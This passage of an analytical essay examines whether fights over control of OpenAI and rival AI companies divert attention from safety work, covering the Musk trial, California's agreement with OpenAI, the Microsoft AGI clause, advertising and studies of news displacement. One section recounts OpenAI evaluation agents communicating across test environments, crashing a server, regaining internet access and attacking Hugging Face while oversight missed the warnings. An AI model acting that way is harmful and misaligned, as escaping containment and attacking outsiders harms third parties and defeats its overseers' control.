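A fight over control is about managers' decisions, so Musk's lawyers also had to ask questions that safety investigations can miss, such as who approved a release, who told the board and whether what they said was true. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that describing the Hugging Face attack as the work of "rogue" agents risks giving OpenAI a defence. They want the officials now examining the attack, including a Senate subcommittee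 and the Federal Trade Commission, to concentrate on what managers decided and how they set up the tests. Officials who do so may find the trial transcript a useful model, even though it doesn't cover the attack.

### Safety as a weapon

The people who brought out this evidence were trying to win a lawsuit. When Musk first sued in 2024, OpenAI said it feared that the case was a pretext for getting access to its technology through discovery, and asked the court to supervise his requests especially closely (Fortune (2024)). At trial, Savitt argued that Musk's concern about safety seemed to grow whenever someone else was in charge, and that he had been content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it.

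OpenAI used safety in much the same way, bringing up xAI's record to discredit Musk rather than to get Grok tested. It also used the lawsuit to demand documents from outside groups such as Encode, which had criticised its restructuring on safety grounds.

The testimony may still be true. Murati gained nothing obvious by helping Musk, and Kolter was describing his own committee's work. But each side looked for the facts that would help its case. Musk needed evidence that Altman was dishonest and had abandoned a charity, while OpenAI needed evidence that Musk was a hypocrite and had waited too long to sue. Neither had to find out whether OpenAI's tests would catch a dangerous model, and the jury learned very little about that.

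Disclosure could even make safety work harder. An engineer who expects a rival's lawyers to read her messages may raise a worry in person instead of writing it down, and an unwritten warning is easier to ignore. Company lawyers tend to encourage this caution. The effect is plausible, but there is no good evidence of how OpenAI's staff changed their habits after Musk sued. If it did occur, it would reduce the written records on which the argument from disclosure depends.

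### Why control might decide safety

OpenAI's founders treated control of the company as a safety question long before they went to court over it. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit arm, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk and Altman. They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", and they shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, would create one. They therefore saw no sense in building a company in which Musk could become the dictator if he chose. Among other questions, they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit.

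These emails became public in November 2024 as exhibits in Musk's lawsuit, so the dispute brought them to light too. At trial the remaining parties repeated the argument. Brockman recalled Musk saying that people needed to know he was in charge. Altman testified that Musk had sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted control to pass to his children after his death. Musk accused Altman of taking a charity for himself. All of them agreed that it matters who controls the most capable AI, but each thought the danger was somebody else controlling it, and the emails can't show which of them was right.

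Encode made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on trusting Musk or any other founder. In December 2024 it asked to file an amicus brief, a submission from someone outside a case, supporting Musk's request that the court block OpenAI's conversion. Encode argued that if AGI was close, the public had a strong interest in having a charity control it, because the law would require the charity to put safety and public benefit first. A company run for investors would have less reason to keep the promise in OpenAI's charter to make way for a safer project. The judge declined to block the conversion in March 2025 but offered Musk an early trial.

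A structure like this protects the public only if the people at the top have the legal power to stop a release, accurate information about it, and the ability to stay in office afterwards. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 had the legal power but, if McCauley is right, lacked reliable information. It also could not withstand the staff revolt, during which McCauley and her colleagues heard that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". She resigned within days. On this evidence, the fight for control left OpenAI with directors who knew less about safety, as Campbell complained, and a chief executive who would be harder to remove.

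### What the attorneys general obtained

The fight over OpenAI's restructuring produced more definite results. In September 2024, news emerged that OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and headquartered in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, it announced in 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation. The two officials then spent months negotiating terms (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

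Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the Californian version on 27 October 2025. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security issues, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. This rule is stricter than the ordinary one for a public benefit corporation.

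The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit, and Kolter, its chair, cannot sit on the company's board, though he can attend all the board's meetings. The committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety. It can order precautions, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Other terms required that a second director serve only the nonprofit within a year, and that a public report on the company's progress towards its mission be issued at least annually.

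Much of this was already in place. The committee had had the power to stop a release since at least 2024, and the memorandum records that it "has and will continue to have" that power. The gain was that OpenAI must now give the attorney general advance notice of any material change, so it can no longer weaken the committee quietly.

The effect of the rule about the mission also depends on what the mission is. Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped all wording about safety from its mission statement when it restructured, and that the statement now commits it to ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". A director who sincerely believed that a faster release would benefit humanity could vote for it and still be considering only the mission.

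The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of the company after the restructuring, a stake then worth $130 billion (CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025)). In March 2026 investors put in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell to about 22 percent, but its value rose to roughly $190 billion. At the trial, one of Microsoft's lawyers asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of the mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more if the board had done its job.

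On the day the restructuring closed, OpenAI announced that the foundation would commit $25 billion to health research and what it called AI resilience, meaning protection against the risks of AI. The memorandum includes neither this pledge nor the size of the stake, so the attorney general cannot use it to hold the foundation to the $25 billion or to a timetable. In March 2026 the foundation said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Not For Private Gain pointed out that a private foundation would have to distribute 5 percent of its assets each year, or $9.5 billion on assets of $190 billion.

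The restructuring, itself a contest over who would govern OpenAI, probably contributed more to this than Musk's lawsuit did. Without the restructuring, there would have been no terms to negotiate. Jennings's office says she began her review in reaction to the news of the conversion, and she would very likely have done so even if Musk had never sued. His strongest contribution may have been the takeover bid, which gave the attorneys general a price to cite when they asked whether the nonprofit was getting enough, though there is no public record that they used it.

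Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had opposed the conversion, called the result a "substantial improvement" on the first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable purpose (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

### Whether the terms have bound OpenAI

Not For Private Gain checked the 20 commitments against public information in September 2026. It found OpenAI compliant with five and presumed compliance with eight more because nothing public suggested otherwise. It judged three potentially breached, one partly met and one uncertain, and two were not yet due. The report's five signatories work for the advocacy groups Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and they had a strong incentive to find a clear breach but did not find one. Still, they could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments from public information. OpenAI has not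 published the contract that gives the safety committee its right of approval.

One term plainly changed the nonprofit's board. It required OpenAI to find a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, and on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses this as a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The uproar may well explain why OpenAI chose someone with Christiano's background, but it had to appoint somebody by the deadline, and the two directors it had added in July didn't meet the requirement because they sit on both boards. Even so, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also govern the company they are supposed to oversee.

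The evidence on the committee's power to delay releases is harder to interpret. Kolter did not say when he made his two formal requests, so they may predate the agreement. If they do, they show that the committee was already working but not what the attorneys general added.

The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test. According to the coalition's account, a team at OpenAI noticed agents from separate test environments communicating with one another as early as May, but didn't understand what it meant. On 27 June the company's responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The agents then got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only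 about a week later, after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Every one of those decisions concerned safety or security, so the directors' duty to consider only the mission should have covered them. But engineers and managers made them, probably without asking a director. The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, did not apply because these models had not been released. Its wider authority over how OpenAI develops models could have applied, but OpenAI has not said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that it has any staff. Such a committee can refuse to approve a finished model that someone brings to it, but it is unlikely to notice a problem in a test that nobody has mentioned to it.

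OpenAI did slow down afterwards. In August it paused some internal work on Astra, its next major model, until it had stronger security controls, and it said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune (2026)). This is the sort of choice the mission rule is meant to produce. But the pause came weeks after a public scandal, and OpenAI attributed it to Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks, a risk its safety framework already covered. The company might have paused the work without any agreement.

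Only Bonta's office and OpenAI are parties to the Californian agreement, so Encode can publish a critical report but has no role in enforcing the terms. Bonta's lawsuit of November 2026 is in San Francisco Superior Court, which the agreement names for disputes, but he brought it under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which would have applied to OpenAI whatever its structure. He is asking for orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any profits from them, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The penalties would be small for a company worth $852 billion unless the court counted violations in the millions, so the orders matter more. The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation, whose control over the company Bonta had negotiated to preserve a year earlier.

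## The case that commercial competition is the common cause

On the third view, control disputes make very little difference to safety and fairness work, because AI companies would compete for capital, customers and a technical lead even without them. That competition gives founders and investors more to fight over, and it also gives managers a reason to skimp on safety and fairness. The other two views both assume that the disputes matter, since one blames them for the neglect of safety and the other welcomes them for exposing it.

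Stuart Russell's "winner take all" remark, which Ortutay and O'Brien reported, contains most of the argument. If he is right about the lead the winner would gain, control of a company that might develop AGI first is worth an expensive lawsuit. An extra month of safety testing is also a serious risk, since a rival could use the month to get ahead. Belief in that lead explains both the litigation and the hurry to finish testing.

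In May 2024 OpenAI closed its Superalignment team, which worked on how to keep AI smarter than people under control. The company had publicly pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team, but Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in protest and said it had been "struggling for compute". In *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) wrote that OpenAI and its competitors were racing to build the most capable and autonomous systems they could, despite OpenAI's promises. He suggested that OpenAI, with its user numbers and valuation growing rapidly, might simply be starting to act like a normal company.

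Musk had filed his first suit less than three months earlier, so the dates also fit the view that the dispute diverted attention from safety work. But Leike's team was short of computing power, which products use heavily and a lawsuit in its first weeks barely uses. The boardroom fight of November 2023 is harder to dismiss as a cause. Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman, was on the losing side, and a team he led may have had less influence afterwards. Salib read the fight and the departures as signs of a single change in the company's priorities, but the fight may have helped cause the departures.

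Axios' *The death of AI idealism*, published during the Musk trial, described the industry's founding principles as giving way to an "arms race for market share". Its best example is the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic for insisting on limits to military use of its AI, including for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost a customer, and the Pentagon still got AI from rivals that accepted the "all lawful use" terms Anthropic had rejected, although OpenAI later promised its users that it would restore part of the limit on surveillance.

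### How a common cause can look like diversion

If competition is the common cause, it separately leads to lawsuits and to neglect of safety work, and the lawsuits themselves have no effect on safety. An observer would still see lawsuits and neglect together, just as if the lawsuits were diverting attention from safety work.

Suppose competition is fierce in half of all quarters and mild in the rest. A company gives safety work 10 percent of its computing power in fierce quarters and 20 percent in mild ones, whether or not it is in a control dispute. Disputes are under way in 80 percent of the fierce quarters and 20 percent of the mild ones. Someone who ignores competition and compares quarters with and without a dispute will find that safety's share averaged 12 percent during disputes (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20) and 18 percent otherwise.

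The six-point gap that looks like diversion disappears when fierce quarters are compared only with other fierce quarters, because safety gets 10 percent in all of them. In the earlier subtraction, removing the dispute but not the competition makes W₀ equal to W₁, so D is zero.

The argument also depends on how managers would use any time and money freed by the end of a dispute. One indication is a December 2025 memo in which Altman declared a "code red" because of pressure from Google's Gemini 3 and other rivals (Fortune, 2025). He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other efforts, including AI agents and advertising (Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In*, 2025). The push involved daily calls and temporary transfers between teams (Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*).

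Musk's lawsuit was pending at the time, but Altman's memo was about competitors' products. He moved people from other projects to the product under the most pressure. If the lawsuit had ended that week, he might well have put the hours it freed into that product too. The projects known to have been delayed were commercial, though, so the memo isn't evidence that competition took people from safety work.

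To have caused the disputes, competition must also have come before them. It did at OpenAI, which Musk and Altman founded largely to develop AGI before Google could, according to Axios. But disputes can also create competitors. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, commercialisation and Altman's leadership, as Goldman (2026) recounts in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, and Musk set up xAI after his own break with OpenAI. If these people had stayed together, fewer companies would be competing now. Some of the damage done by competition may therefore result from these earlier disputes, although that is no reason to blame the recent lawsuits, which began after the rival companies existed.

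### Advertising in ChatGPT

Tangermann reports in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that Altman once called advertising a "last resort" for ChatGPT. But in January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements on ChatGPT's free tier and cheapest subscription. The company promised in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisements would not influence answers, and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers or optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

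Anthropic responded with several satirical commercials for the Super Bowl in February, with headlines such as "Betrayal" and "Deception". Their tagline, which referred to Anthropic's own chatbot, was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gave the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore the possible causes, while one that depends on advertising would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argued that even advertisements kept separate from the answers would reward a company for keeping people in the chat longer, though the most useful conversation might be short.

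Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest" and said Anthropic sold an expensive product to rich people, while OpenAI needed to reach billions who can't pay for subscriptions. His reply raised a fairness issue, because subscriptions exclude people who can't afford them and advertising can pay for their access. Anthropic said it was serving such people in other ways, including discounts for nonprofits and a free version of Claude.

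The quarrel seems to have used mostly marketing money and executives' time at both companies. Anthropic spent millions of dollars on the commercials. Greg Brockman and OpenAI's marketing chief went online to deny fabricated stories about OpenAI's Super Bowl commercial. Both companies kept working on their products and released new flagship models the same week. There is no sign that either took safety researchers off their work to fight over advertising.

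Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the advertising itself in the week the tests began. She had spent two years there helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, and guiding early safety policies. In an essay for the New York Times, which DT Next republished, she wrote that advertising was not immoral and that AI was expensive to run. She objected that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, partly because they thought it had no hidden agenda. She expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules but thought later ones might not, since the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules".

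Hitzig also rejected the idea that the only choice was between advertising and expensive subscriptions. She suggested that businesses that use AI in place of employees could pay a surcharge to subsidise everyone else, as American telecom companies pay into a fund for rural and low-income customers. Alternatively, a board that had binding powers and included user representatives could control how OpenAI used conversations for advertising, or a trust or cooperative could hold the data on users' behalf.

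Safety work was lost to monetisation when she left. Her departure would count as diversion only if the dispute had caused it, but she objected to OpenAI's decision, which came before Anthropic's commercials. She would presumably have objected just as much if Anthropic had said nothing.

No safety decision appears to have changed because of the quarrel. OpenAI said in January that it would not show advertisements to users it believed were under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated those limits when the tests began, the day after the Super Bowl. In March OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and prepared to expand abroad. But users can trust a product that is manipulating them, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users cannot check whether OpenAI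 has adjusted an answer to favour a product.

By October OpenAI was offering advertising in 89 countries, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Competition explains that expansion better than the dispute with Anthropic does. OpenAI wanted to serve a very large audience for free and needed a way to pay for it.

### Microsoft and the AGI clause

OpenAI's dispute with Microsoft, its largest outside investor, affected safety policy more directly. Under their 2019 agreement, Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board decided the company had achieved AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* explains that the clause was meant to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up solely with one profit-driven company.

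In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft made a safeguard against concentrated power depend partly on a profit forecast. Microsoft's exclusive rights would also end if OpenAI's board found, using a method Microsoft had approved, that its AI could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to. For the earliest investors, that total was about $100 billion, according to reporting collected in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026).

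By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to its restructuring and wanted to reduce the 20 percent of revenue it paid to Microsoft. Microsoft wanted to extend its rights beyond 2030 and remove the clause under which a declaration of AGI could end its access to OpenAI's models. The definition of AGI therefore mattered a great deal to both companies. The Decoder reported that Altman suggested AGI was in sight, while Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed this as hype and said the real test would be 10 percent growth in the world economy.

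OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated for nearly a year, and their executives met daily at one stage, according to Nolan (2025), in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*. The talks demanded a lot of time from a few senior people. It is unknown how they would otherwise have spent that time, and the two companies had plenty of other business to discuss.

Microsoft (2025) announced the first settlement in October. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032. Those rights now covered models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The announcement did not define those guardrails. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, so the settlement added a potential competitor in AGI development.

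Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again in April 2026, after Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Microsoft (2026) said that under the new terms OpenAI's payments continue to 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with the total capped. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both concluded that the AGI condition was gone.

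OpenAI and Microsoft had therefore removed a clause with a safety purpose while negotiating over revenue. Competition made OpenAI willing to trade it, because the company needed billions of dollars for models and data centres, and investors including SoftBank had promised money on condition that it restructured. But Microsoft had asked for the removal, and it could use its veto over the restructuring as leverage. If Microsoft had consented without asking for changes, OpenAI would have kept the clause despite facing the same competitors, so the dispute had an effect of its own.

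In safety terms, OpenAI's board at most gave up some power to keep a very capable system from a commercial partner. The clause would not have made a model safer or paid for any tests, and by 2025 its financial version had little to do with danger.

### Preparing to sell shares

Musk's suit had threatened OpenAI's plan to go public, which also needed the restructuring that Microsoft was holding up. Anthropic's preparations to go public are more useful for judging the effect of competition, because its founders were not suing one another for control. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its S-1, the document for its share sale, to the Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026, and the full text became public in October.

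Critics then argued over what Anthropic told investors about danger in its IPO filing. The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*) complained that the filing included little about the risks to everyone else and called for a second prospectus to cover them.

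In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety closely, writes that the company seems to be trying to sound as normal as possible. In his view, the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also reads it as saying that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own, and that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. A company that has told investors this will find it awkward to delay such work later, even if nobody sues it.

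Preparing the document must have taken many hours from lawyers and finance staff, and probably some from the people who understand the risks best. It is harder to find a safety decision that the share sale changed. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. According to a critical essay, *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, that promise was gone from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February. The policy now has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, which suggests Anthropic was thinking about its rivals when it wrote the policy. The change came more than three months before the draft filing. The prospect of a share sale may still have influenced it, but the timing can't show that.

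Anthropic has since put off its next frontier pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training a new model, until at least January 2027. It has also introduced a 14-day wait before its researchers can use a newly trained frontier model, according to a summary of related news in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Anthropic could hardly have done this if competition left companies no choice, so managers still decide how cautious to be, even though competition puts cautious companies at a disadvantage.

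### Whether revenue pays for safety

Altman said in court that commercial success makes safety work possible. Researchers who want to study the most capable models need someone to build them, which costs billions of dollars. Salib, a critic of OpenAI, accepted part of this argument, writing in 2024 that the company was arguably the best place in the world for a safety researcher to work because of its systems, staff and resources.

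The companies' statements about specific sources of revenue support the argument less. OpenAI wrote in February 2026 that advertising helps pay for infrastructure, supports wider access and lets it "keep improving the intelligence and capabilities we offer". Anthropic wrote that it reinvests revenue from subscriptions and business contracts "into improving Claude for our users". Neither mentioned safety research in those passages. Improving a chatbot can include making it safer, but these statements don't commit either company to a safety budget.

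Advertising is also still a modest source of revenue. EconoTimes reported that ChatGPT's advertising was earning money at an annual rate of $3 billion after the Cyber Monday shopping spike. Even at that holiday pace, which may not last, advertising would bring in less than a tenth of the about $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI projects for 2026.

Whether revenue helps safety depends on both total spending and the share that goes to safety. If a company spends $10 billion on research and 10 percent of that goes to safety, safety gets $1 billion. If research spending then doubles to $20 billion and safety's share falls to 6 percent, safety gets $1.2 billion, while spending on all other research rises from $9 billion to $18.8 billion. Executives would be right that growth has paid for more safety work, as would critics who say that safety has fallen behind. The Superalignment team's trouble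 getting computing power from a fast-growing company suggests that revenue does not automatically reach safety researchers.

Competition can also reward safety. In 2025, Anthropic put up billboards in San Francisco that read "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama", which many people took as a reference to OpenAI's boardroom fight. If customers choose a company because they think it is careful, its managers have a commercial reason to spend money on safety. But competition for customers' trust probably does more for the visible kinds of safety, because customers can see a billboard or an advertisement in a chat window much more easily than they can judge whether a company has tested its models for dangerous abilities.

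### Telling the two explanations apart

If competition is the common cause, a company with no control dispute should do about as little safety work as a competitor that has one. That comparison is valid only if both companies face similar competitive pressure. A company that is losing customers may attract lawsuits and also cut its safety budget, so it would do less safety work than a more secure rival even if the lawsuits had no effect.

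Changes within one company could also help distinguish diversion from competition. The May 2026 verdict ended a trial for OpenAI but left its competitors in place. If its safety work recovered soon afterwards, that would favour diversion, provided that nothing else explained the recovery. However, the attack on Hugging Face that July gave OpenAI a separate reason to add safeguards. The release of Gemini 3 in late 2025 increased the competitive pressure on OpenAI without adding a lawsuit, so if safety work shrank in the following weeks, competition would be the more likely cause.

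Both explanations can be partly right. Competition might account for most of the neglect, while a trial took a further few percent of the time available for safety. Someone who holds the common-cause view can accept that, as long as the disputes cause a much smaller loss than competition does.

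## Evidence on public and media attention

Nobody appears to have measured whether disputes over control of AI companies displace news about AI's harms. The closest evidence comes from research on how other kinds of news displace each other, and from experiments on how people react to headlines about different AI risks.

### How issues compete

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource. In their model, newspapers, legislatures and other public arenas each have a "carrying capacity", a limit on how many problems they can handle at once. Problems compete for places and need sustained drama to keep them. The arenas also affect one another, so a problem that gains attention in one tends to spread to others.

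A trial between two famous enemies is dramatic. KQED's reading list for its podcast about the trial included a WIRED article on the fancy cushions people sat on in court. A study of biased hiring software seems very unlikely to get that kind of attention. But because these arenas are linked, a trial could also bring AI to the notice of legislators who had ignored it.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, tested a stronger version of the idea, in which one issue can gain attention only if another loses it. He pointed out that an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories. Even when survey respondents could name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

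Zhu studied attention to the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. He counted stories about each issue on the front page of the New York Times and on three networks' evening news, then compared the counts with polls asking Americans to name the country's most important problem. If attention is zero-sum, news about each issue should draw people's concern away from the other two.

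As Zhu expected, news of the government shutdown in October 1990 drew people's concern from the war to the deficit, and the military build-up in the Gulf later drew it back. But news about either the war or the deficit increased concern about the recession. Zhu's explanation was that reporters covering either issue often speculated about the damage to the economy.

This test was small, with three issues and 16 polls, and Zhu had to estimate public opinion for the weeks between polls. Thirty years later, Peng and Zhu (2022) wrote in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* that it was still unsettled whether public issues mainly compete with or help one another.

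The recession result may be the best guide to the AI disputes. A lawsuit over OpenAI is related to the dangers of AI, much as the war was related to the economy, so coverage could increase concern about those dangers if reporters make the connection. But related subjects can also compete for attention. In the months after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, attention to the ferry's owner displaced attention to the government, both in the news and on social media. Some people complain that the Musk trial similarly turned a question about rules into one about personalities.

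Roth (2026) argues in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites* that reporters mostly covered the trial as a contest between elite rivals, with the public as bystanders, and gave little prominence to how AI would affect ordinary people. The article is an opinion piece, and checking its claim would require counting how many trial stories discussed those effects.

### When other news crowded out disasters

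*News Droughts, News Floods, and U. S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) provides the best evidence that competing news can change what governments do. Eisensee and Strömberg examined 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American television networks covered about 10 percent of them, and the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance provided relief for 19 percent.

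Worse disasters attract both more news coverage and more aid, so a correlation between the two would not show that coverage increases aid. To isolate the effect of coverage, Eisensee and Strömberg used the dates of the Olympic Games, which take up news time but have nothing to do with how much help disaster victims need.

They also created a daily measure of "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical newscast gave to its top three stories. One of the highest readings came on 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder. The top three segments took up an average of 16 and a half minutes that day, and NBC covered nothing else.

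When the top three stories took 2.4 minutes more than usual, a disaster's chance of coverage fell by 4 percentage points and its chance of relief by 3. During the Olympics, the chance of coverage fell by about 5 points and the chance of relief by about 6. These effects are large, given that only one disaster in ten makes the news.

News coverage mainly affected relief for disasters that were just newsworthy enough to be reported on a quiet news day. It raised their chance of receiving relief by about 68 percentage points, although the estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be as low as 20. Across all disasters, the average effect was probably no more than 16 points, because an enormous earthquake gets aid whatever else is on television and a minor landslide gets none.

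If AI news works in the same way, a trial would barely reduce coverage of the biggest safety stories, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which would have made the news during any trial. Most technical papers on bias would also be unaffected, because they would not make the news anyway. A trial would be more likely to displace moderately newsworthy stories, such as an audit that finds a moderately serious fault in a widely used product.

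The comparison with AI has two weaknesses. The Olympics are unrelated to floods, whereas a story about the OpenAI trial can also discuss AI safety. Disaster relief could also be decided much faster than AI legislation. An American ambassador could declare a disaster within days and release up to $25,000, but legislation takes months or years, which leaves time for coverage of a subject to recover after a three-week loss.

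News space is also less limited than it was when coverage had to fit into a half-hour newscast, although reporters' time is still limited. Outside money can add reporters. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) describes how the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, pays journalists to spend several months in newsrooms covering AI. One of its fellows, working at NBC News, first reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. In this case, money meant to expand coverage of AI's effects paid for a story about a company's legal tactics that affected groups working on safety.

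### Why counts matter as well as shares

Suppose a newspaper usually runs 100 stories about AI in a given period, 20 of them about safety. It then adds 30 stories about a trial and drops nothing. Safety's share falls from 20 percent to about 15 percent (20 ÷ 130), although the paper still runs all 20 safety stories. If the trial stories instead replace 30 of the usual stories in proportion across topics, safety loses six stories and its share falls to 14 percent.

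| Situation | All AI stories | Safety stories | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trial | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Trial adds 30 stories | 130 | 20 | 15% |
| Trial replaces 30 stories | 100 | 14 | 14% |
| An election halves AI coverage | 50 | 10 | 20% |

The election removed ten safety stories, more than either trial. Measured only by shares, however, the election appears to have had no effect, and the two trials appear to have had nearly the same effect. A study of displacement therefore has to report the number of stories as well as the percentages.

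Counts can mislead too. If a reader opens five AI stories a week however many the paper publishes, 30 extra trial stories could reduce the number of safety stories she reads, even though the paper still publishes all 20. For readers with limited time, safety's share of AI coverage may matter more than the count. Researchers also have to decide how to classify a trial story that spends half its length on Mira Murati's testimony about a skipped safety review, and they will overstate the loss of safety coverage if they classify it as business.

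Most analyses of AI news classify stories by type of harm and report each type's share of coverage, so they offer little evidence on whether corporate disputes divert attention. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) compared news from six regions of the world. In one region, 50.9 percent of the articles mentioned risks to society, 32.9 percent mentioned legal risks or risks to people's rights, and 6.7 percent mentioned existential risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the share of coverage varied between countries for every category except privacy and security. These figures suggest that existential risks did not dominate AI news, but they can't show whether a corporate dispute reduced coverage of other topics.

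Research on AI coverage is also fairly new, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the body of large-scale research on how people discuss AI as still relatively small. One earlier study it reviews sorted AI news into four narratives, none of which fits a dispute over who owns a company: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and enthusiasm for faster development.

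*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), an analysis of financial news, gives a better idea of what corporate stories contain. Researchers used software to group articles into 18 topics by the words they shared, then reviewed the 20 most typical articles in each. They counted an article as being about AI risk if it seriously connected AI with an actual or possible harm. In a topic whose most common words included "OpenAI", "Microsoft", "Nvidia" and "revenue", 10 of the 20 articles met this definition. In another, whose most common words included "Musk", "Tesla", "Facebook" and "child", 15 did.

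Business news about AI companies therefore often discusses harm. But when the researchers matched their topics to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts AI risks into seven domains, three domains received no weight. Two of these were discrimination and the safety failures of AI systems themselves, which are central to fairness work and safety work respectively. The samples were small and came from the financial press, which has less reason than a general newspaper to write about discrimination. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a corporate story about some harm from AI makes up for a missing story about safety or fairness.

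### Experiments on extinction headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments testing the older claim that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. The experiments involved 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the UK in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Each of the 10,800 participants took part in only one experiment.

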